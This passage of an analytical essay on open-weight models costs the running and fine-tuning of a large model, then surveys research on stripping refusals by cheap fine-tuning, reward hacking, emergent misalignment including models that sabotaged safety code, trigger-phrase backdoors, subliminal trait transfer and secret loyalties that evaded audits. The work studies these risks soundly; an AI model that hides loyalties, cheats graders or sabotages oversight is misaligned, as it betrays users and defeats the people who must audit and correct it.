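Running K3 at scale takes far more hardware. In one of SGLang's tested setups, a server with eight B300s could handle about 100 requests at a time. Running 10,000 copies of an AI agent at once would therefore take about 100 such servers, or 800 B300s, costing $35 million to $65 million a year. The number of servers would depend on how long the agents' tasks are and how much of the time they wait for other software. Sarı's index covers 75 rental providers, not all of which have 800 suitable chips. With large technology companies and well-equipped states included, a few hundred actors worldwide might be able to run K3 at this scale. This is a guess, but tens of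 thousands would be hard to believe.

Everyone else can rent K3 from a host by the token. Seven providers were already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote on release day, and Outlook Business cites analysts who expect few users to run the model on their own hardware. Customers who rent lack the independence that usually comes with an open-weight model, because their host can monitor them or cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can. But they can move to another host, which customers of a closed model often can't.

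### Retraining it

Retraining covers a wide range of effort. The cheap end is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If $W$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA restricts the change to

$$\Delta = BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is small. A table with 7,168 rows and columns contains about 51 million weights. With $r = 32$, the two smaller tables together contain about 459,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

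On the day of K3's release, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) described a training run of this kind on 64 GB300 accelerators. K3 attempted mathematics problems, and the software adjusted the adapter to make successful attempts more likely. After 12 hours, K3's score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, had risen from 43.3% to 76.7%. Sarı has no price for GB300s, but at the B300 rate the run would have cost

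$$64 \times 12 \times \$9.32 \approx \$7{,}200.$$

The run shows that an organisation with a modest budget can change the behaviour of a model this large, and removing a model's safeguards may take even less training. The result probably doesn't mean that K3 became much better at mathematics, though. K3 always reasons at length before it answers, and correct solutions longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

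Heavy retraining changes all the weights and needs much more memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the adjustment for the current step and running averages of earlier adjustments. For K3 that comes to 44.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 156 B300s before the training software processed any data.

The computation is cheaper than one might expect. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so a trillion tokens of new text would take about

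$$6 \times (104 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. If an H100 manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, that is about 430,000 accelerator-hours, or $1.7 million in rent. A cluster of 1,024 H100s would finish in 18 days. A model with hundreds of experts often uses the hardware less efficiently than this, so the bill could easily double. Pre-training a large model from scratch typically uses tens of trillions of tokens and costs correspondingly more.

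Thousands of companies could pay $1.7 million or even $4 million, but far fewer could spend it well. Doing so takes either a trillion tokens worth training on or tasks a computer can grade, plus engineers who can keep a run across a thousand accelerators from going wrong. Even for the LoRA run, LMSYS had to build new software with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA to handle K3's unusual design. Once such software is public, other teams can reuse it, so the technical barrier is falling. For now, perhaps a few dozen organisations could substantially improve a model like K3 rather than just adapt it, and most of them are probably developers that already train their own large models.

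### How far open models trail the frontier

An organisation that can run and retrain an open-weight model is still using one that trails the best closed models. Published figures for this lag range from about three to nine months.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag for the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI published a similar estimate in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a blog post, uses a different combined score, from Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has an estimate for cyber tasks only. By late November 2026, there were also reports of a longer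 lag than any of these estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average for leading open models on the Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The same average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | The open model GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
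| UK AISI | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Reports of late November 2026 | The upper end of the gap | Up to 9 months |

These figures can all be reasonable because a lag in months depends on the point from which one measures. In yaroslavvb's method, an open model appears on date $D$ with score $S$, and $T(S)$ is the date on which any closed model first scored at least $S$:

$$\text{lag} = D - T(S).$$

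GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 reached it, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the formula doesn't count that nine-point difference. It measures only how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have just matched. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* calls this the backward-looking gap. It distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model and can't be known until one of them does.

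The difference is largest after a closed developer makes a big jump. The backward-looking lag stays short as long as new open models only match what closed models could do before the jump, and it grows when they have to match the model that made the jump. Epoch AI's later comparison includes a newer closed model than any in the May average, so the rise from four months to six or seven could reflect such a jump and doesn't prove that open developers have slowed down. A maximum lag of nine months is also consistent with an average of four.

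How close a model seems to the frontier also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in an independent British test of cyber skills, and also behind in mathematics. The Decoder takes this as a possible sign of distillation, which mainly copies the skills that the distiller asked about. But the scores could also be uneven because the company put more work into the skills that popular benchmarks measure.

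How far an open model lags behind closed models can depend on the score threshold used. In the discussion under *How far behind are open models*, a commenter calculated the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026. It passed some thresholds 5 months after the first closed models did, and lower thresholds 8 or 9 months after. The longer lags may be partly due to gaps in testing, because another open model might have passed the lower thresholds sooner if anyone had tested it.

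Luck makes the lag look longer too. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that happened to do unusually well on the test, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early pass. A bias in the other direction may be more important. These comparisons count from the day the public could use a closed model, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. An actor with K3 is further behind the models OpenAI or Anthropic has internally than behind the ones they sell.

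For general ability in released models, most of the evidence fits a lag of four to seven months. A longer lag is plausible in areas where open models are weak. But the lag is a poor measure of what a model can be used for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Even if the lag stayed at six months for years, open models could become able to do far more for both good and bad owners.

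### The family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, even if only a few dozen organisations can retrain a model like K3 heavily. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of them and reconstructed family trees by linking models to their declared parents. The trees differ widely in size and depth, and some lineages extend over many rounds of modification.

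The trees are based on what uploaders declare, so they leave out private derivatives, such as a military's, and any model whose uploader doesn't name its parent. But the number of uploads exaggerates the number of distinct systems, because many uploads are the same model in a compressed format. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's base models. In the three-owner example, a compressed copy of the hospital's model would increase the number of uploads without adding a system with a new goal.

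Much of this activity relies on a few model families. Longpre and colleagues tracked 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. They found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies, and suggested that the market might be concentrating again around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Thousands of organisations may therefore depend on the decisions of a few base-model developers, including any mistakes they made in training.

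Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, often in violation of the parent's terms. Documentation becomes shorter and relies more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a distant descendant of K3 might therefore find a licence that permits everything and omits the clause about hosting companies, with no useful account of what the intermediate developers changed.

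Laufer and colleagues also found that, in traits such as licence, language and documentation, two derivatives of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This suggests that people modify models in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether the derivatives behave alike or pursue similar goals.

K3's size limits who can make derivatives of it. Most hobbyists work with models that fit on one or two graphics cards, and many of the uploads on Hugging Face come from them. Adapters make it easier to create derivatives of very large models, because a host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different small adapter for each customer. Thousands of K3 derivatives with many different owners could then run on the machines of a few hosts, and any one of those hosts could switch off a large number of them at once.

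### Who has the computing power

Relatively few actors control the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 large AI computing clusters built since 2019. Private companies owned 40% of the clusters' total performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025. By location, the United States had about 75%, China about 15%, and all other countries combined about 10%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total and may miss secret or poorly documented sites, especially in China, so the exact shares are uncertain, though only a very large error could hide an even distribution.

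The biggest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 accelerators, and companies have built larger ones since. At 32 accelerators per copy, 200,000 H100s could run 6,250 copies of K3. A hospital firm running one copy would have the same weights as the cluster's owner but less than a six-thousandth of the capacity to use them. The owner could also use the cluster to train a better model.

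The location and ownership of chips don't determine who can use them. A company in Brazil can rent accelerators in Texas, and a government can take over a data centre on its own territory. But the company renting accelerators depends on their owner and on American law, and it may lose access in a crisis, when it needs them most. A state without large data centres can download every open model and still have little independent capacity to run them.

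How much this inequality matters depends on the task. A criminal group that wants to break into one company's network may need only one copy of K3, and the fact that a cloud provider owns thousands of times more chips does little to protect that company. When more computing power keeps helping, as in running a large workforce of AI agents or developing the next model, thousands of small owners may accomplish less than one large one. The number of derivatives is therefore a reasonable first guide to how many people might misuse a model, but a poor guide to how many could compete with the owner of a very large cluster.

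## What can a new owner change by fine-tuning?

The mathematics run on Kimi K3 used about $7,200 worth of chip time, so a hospital firm or a criminal group can afford to retrain a model near the frontier. It may not get the system it wants, because some changes are hard even for the best-funded laboratories, though others are so easy that owners make them by accident.

### What the training does

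An owner can fine-tune a model on examples or on rewards. Training on examples, called supervised fine-tuning, works like distillation, except that the answers don't have to come from another model. The hospital firm might use a few thousand notes that its doctors wrote. Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, doesn't need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs.

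Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities $p$ have moved from the old ones. The best possible solution is

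$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the reward multiplies the odds of whatever the base model already did. Suppose a good answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds of a good answer then rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model wrote notes in the right style once in 100 attempts, the trained model does so more than 99% of the time. If it found the right answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model still finds it only about once in 45 million. In practice it wouldn't even get that far, because a grader can't reward an attempt that the model never makes. Long training runs can partly get around this by rewarding partial successes and building on them, but that takes far more computing power and many well-designed tasks.

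Fine-tuning takes little computation mainly because it uses little data. For a given model, computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning's share of the original training computation is roughly the ratio of the two token counts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on up to 305 million, about 1,800 times fewer. Low-rank adapters also save memory, since the software keeps training records only for the small add-on.

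The small amount of data is enough because the model already has the abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A little more training on a relevant task can bring back a capability that the wrapper hid. This helps the hospital firm, but it is also the main reason safeguards are so fragile.

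### How easily refusals disappear

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the early evidence, which dates from 2023. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hostile examples, or even on harmless data, weakened a model's safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat with less than $200 of computing power. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer could at least notice and cut off the customer.

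Those models are long out of date, but more safety training since then hasn't solved the problem. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b extensive safety training with its latest methods. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's own staff could still bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general tests.

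Owners can also weaken the refusals without meaning to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on medical exam questions and, separately, on a general collection of instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in both cases. The hospital firm could therefore end up with a model that answers questions about poisons more freely than the one it downloaded, and it might never notice, because its staff have no reason to ask such questions. *RefusalGuard* also tested a method that preserves the internal patterns behind refusals during fine-tuning, which kept refusal rates high on the same data. This method helps owners who want to keep the safeguards, but the criminal group will fine-tune some other way.

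Some models have few safeguards to remove. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, warns that fine-tuning on even commonly used, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards.

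Refusal rates vary widely between models. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology prompts and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%. Some of the difference may not come from the weights. The older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, and *BioTIER* attributes the gap between Anthropic's models to the company's ASL-3 protections. Someone who stole the weights would not get Anthropic's separate classifiers, so the stolen model might refuse less often than it did in the test.

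### Safeguards that withstand some retraining

Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. One approach is to change how the finished model processes hazardous material. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on such text but unchanged on ordinary text. Latent adversarial training, which can supplement this, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains against the result. But attackers can consistently undo such methods within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

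O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the hazardous knowledge out of the model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data with and without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. A lightweight program searched each document for blocklisted terms and passed the more than 90% that contained fewer than two. In one version of the filter, a small language model then read some of the rest and decided which to keep. Running that model added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version dropped everything the word search caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

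The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers also tested knowledge related to biological threats, as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. The filtered models scored at the level of random guessing on this test when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods had withstood.

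| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Hazardous knowledge stays low | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Putting the missing information in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the information in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two defences improved the results against several attacks, but no combination stopped the attack in the last row. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little if people can easily find the same hazardous information online. This argument is weaker if the model can also explain the material and correct the reader's mistakes.

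Ten thousand steps isn't much training either. Each of the hostile runs took about 17 hours on two H200 accelerators, which would cost roughly $160 at the November rental price in Sarı's index. Anyone who can pay that could also afford a run ten times as long. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. The public dataset and tests behind this experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling dangerous material would take rarer expertise, though a state weapons programme could probably do it.

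The result also comes from small models without the usual chatbot training, tested with multiple-choice questions about a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It may not carry over to a model with 2.8 trillion weights. A larger model might learn a forbidden fact from the few documents the filter misses, or work it out from facts the filter allows. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also suggests this. The company filtered hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model no worse at biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced in this way. One explanation is that half the documents still contain most of the facts.

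Filtering training data works better for some hazards than others. Detailed facts about pathogens come from a small share of scientific writing, so a developer can drop much of that writing and lose fairly little else. Hacking is harder to separate out because programmers have to find and understand security flaws to repair them, and attackers need the same skills. Removing everything that teaches a model to find flaws would probably damage its ability to write good software, which is what many customers want it for. Casper and colleagues still list the separation of offensive from defensive cyber skills as an open question.

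Filtering is also a poor way to control what a model is willing to do. In 2025, two research teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity or obedience to harmful requests, which don't depend on any particular fact. This seems right, and it limits what filtering can achieve when a model has many owners. A developer may be able to publish a model that knows little about pathogens, but it can't make a model useless to fraudsters by removing documents and still keep it helpful to hospitals.

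### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not rely on gpt-oss-120b's refusals after release, so it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by fine-tuning the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

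OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level on OpenAI's scale at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

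The answer to both was no. The retrained models did worse overall than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below High. In biology, the retrained version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training. An internal safety group reviewed the first conclusion and agreed, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

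This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses. It may even have slightly overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to rival open models, because those models didn't get the same extra training and an attacker could have made them stronger. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its result applies to the training methods of 2025, whereas anyone with the weights can try again with better methods.

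The second question also sets a standard that weakens over time. If each developer only has to show that its model adds little to the open models already available, small steps can lead to a level that nobody would have accepted in one go. Asking about an absolute threshold avoids this, provided developers stop when they reach it.

### Training for the wrong thing

Giving a model a goal is harder than removing a restriction, because training uses only the examples or rewards the owner provides, and these may not capture what the owner wants.

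In the earlier example, the hospital firm rewarded its model for shortening the waiting lists. Suppose the reward is the number of people removed from the list, and 300 people are waiting for 40 free appointments. Booking the appointments well removes 40 people, while cancelling 200 referrals removes 200. The cancellations earn five times the reward, so training will favour them once the model has tried them, a problem usually called reward hacking.

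A better reward wouldn't remove the whole problem. Suppose the model had no access to referrals during training, so that it could shorten the list only by booking appointments efficiently. A model that aims to treat patients and one that aims to shorten the list would then produce the same training records. The difference would appear only after the firm connected the system to the referral database. The owner can't determine the model's goal by inspecting its weights, so it has to anticipate such situations and test for them.

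### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained a security flaw the user was not warned about. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

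In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to learn the character of an assistant that harms someone who trusts it, along with the code.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after such training. They found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that strongly influenced whether a model gave misaligned answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and an adapter of rank 1,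 the smallest possible, was enough to cause misalignment. A tiny $\Delta$ can have broad effects if it activates something already in $W$.

The hospital firm's data wouldn't normally contain thousands of pieces of bad advice, but a badly chosen reward could produce similar results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

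This damage can be fixed, sometimes with little effort. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the damage by blocking the cheating or by making the safety training more varied. "Inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to general misbehaviour. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, training on insecure code did not cause general misbehaviour when the code was requested for a class.

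But an owner has to know something is wrong before it can use most of these fixes. After standard safety training, the cheating model behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, so someone who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. This is worrying for anyone who downloads a distant, barely documented descendant of a popular model.

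These experiments don't show that a careless owner will create an AI with a stable plan of its own. The affected models gave acceptable answers most of the time, and bad answers to questions about ruling the world are weak evidence of a lasting goal. The sabotage is more serious because the model was doing actual work, although the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn.

### What a modest owner can and can't achieve

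With a few thousand dollars, an owner can reliably train a model to behave in ways the owner can demonstrate or check. The hospital firm can get notes in its own format, and the military can get summaries that follow its reporting rules. Both can check a sample by hand. The behaviour is most dependable in situations similar to the training examples, and that may be good enough for routine work.

With the same budget, the criminal group can remove the model's refusals, but that doesn't make the model loyal to the group. It would help any user, including a rival gang that copied the files. Removing refusals probably doesn't accidentally make the model hostile either. In tests by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to accept harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on insecure code.

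Adding knowledge or skills that the base model lacks is much more expensive. It takes specialised data, experts who can judge the results and enough computing power for a long training run. OpenAI had all of these when it retrained gpt-oss, and the retrained model still didn't reach the level of OpenAI's own o3. An attacker with less money will usually do better to wait a few months for a stronger open model and remove its refusals, if it has any.

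The hardest thing to train into a model is a goal that holds in situations the owner didn't anticipate. The military might want a system that obeys only its commanders, even when it loses contact with them or an enemy feeds it false orders. A few thousand examples of obedience can't ensure that. A large laboratory can build many more test situations and look for warning signs inside the model, but Anthropic's experiment shows that even a laboratory's standard safety training can fix a model's behaviour in conversation without fixing its behaviour as an agent. An owner with modest resources has fewer ways to detect such a failure. Much of what its system does outside the fine-tuned task will depend on the base model, and therefore on decisions by a developer the owner may never have dealt with.

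## Do systems built from the same weights share goals?

If a hundred organisations fine-tune the same base model, each of their systems keeps whatever its owner didn't train away. The systems may therefore share an unwanted goal even if their owners want different things. Or the systems may just make the same mistakes, which would be a problem but wouldn't make them a single actor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

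Derivatives can pick up traits from each other even after their owners have trained them separately. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student from the same base model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

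In one of their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training changed only a rank-1 adapter. Adapters are the cheap way to fine-tune a large model, so owners with modest budgets may be the most exposed. If the hospital firm trained its adapter on sample notes from someone else's derivative of the same model, the adapter could pick up a quirk that nobody would notice by reading the notes.

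A simplified calculation, in the spirit of the explanation Cloud and colleagues gave, shows why a shared base model helps. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher has weights $W + \Delta_T$ and the student still has $W$. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs on the number lists differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

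$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T.$$

Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The sum can't be negative, so the step never works against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. A student with unrelated weights has a different $J$, and most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the step to move the student towards it.

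Several experiments fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families. A Qwen student named the cat 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, and 1.2% afterward. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher with extra training in counting letters passed on some of this skill through its answers to ordinary instructions, but only to a student with the same base model. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student (9.3%).

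But transfer between different models is possible. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model, with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
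| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits passed between different models more consistently when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it as a teacher in this way.

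Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They trained one student with opening instructions that called it ChatGPT. Under those instructions, it mentioned its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 98% of answers, but when the instructions called it Qwen, it did so in only 1%. Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues have produced the effect without adapters, so the title is too strong. The sensitivity to context is still a good reason to doubt that subliminal traits would affect everything a derivative does. A favourite animal is also very different from a goal that a system pursues against opposition. The most useful result for counting actors is that traits pass more easily between closely related models than between models whose training has diverged.

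### Hidden behaviours and secret loyalties

Someone could also deliberately plant a backdoor in a base model, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. Training the model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes hid the backdoor without removing it. A new owner's fine-tuning is usually less thorough than a developer's safety training and isn't aimed at the backdoor, so a backdoor in $W$ would probably survive in most light derivatives.

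A secret loyalty, which makes a model covertly advance the interests of one particular person or organisation, could affect how many independent actors there are. If a hundred derivatives inherited the same loyalty from their base model, they would share a goal, whatever their owners wanted.

Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version of this. They trained Qwen models of three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked such views, and at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

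The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty with five standard methods of questioning a model, taking 30 answers each time. All five methods failed every time when the auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty. They also failed when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditors knew who the politician was, the highest success rate for any method on any model was 17%. Without the politician's name, an automated auditing program called Petri also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

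Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share shrank. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't do this, because the developer hasn't released the data. But they do have the weights, and Lamerton and Roger cite researchers who found backdoors and hidden objectives by examining a model's internal activity. It is still unclear whether this works on a model whose maker trained it to evade such checks.

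So a derivative's owner can't rule out a planted loyalty by asking the model questions. It is much less certain that such a loyalty could turn derivatives into a coordinated group. The models in this experiment gave bad advice in one kind of conversation, which doesn't require a long-term plan or awareness that other models share the loyalty.

### Shared mistakes

There is better evidence that copies fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents running the same model got the same forecasting questions wrong. The average correlation between their errors was $\rho = 0.68$, where 0 means that two agents err independently and 1 that they always err together. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent forecasters that $N$ agents are worth:

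$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred would provide only about as much as 1.5. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures measure the size and direction of errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.68 above. They probably also exaggerate how alike the models' reasoning is. If three careful forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three make the same large error although none of them reasoned badly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) partly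 avoids this problem by correcting for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, and still found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

Correlated errors can do a lot of harm without any common goal. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on separate systems that share pre-trained components and systematically exclude the same people. If several hospital firms use derivatives that overlook the same kind of patient, a second opinion from another firm would do little to help those patients. The firms' systems would still compete for every other patient. Similarly, with emergent misalignment, two owners who make the same training mistake may get equally badly behaved systems that don't have the goal of helping each other.

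Models that act as judges may also favour answers from similar models, which *Great Models Think Alike* calls "affinity bias". A judge is likely to rate an answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, which explains the bias more simply than loyalty to related models does. To show loyalty, an experiment would have to find a model helping a related model whose answer was no better, even when doing so harmed its own task or its owner.

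### The Hugging Face incident

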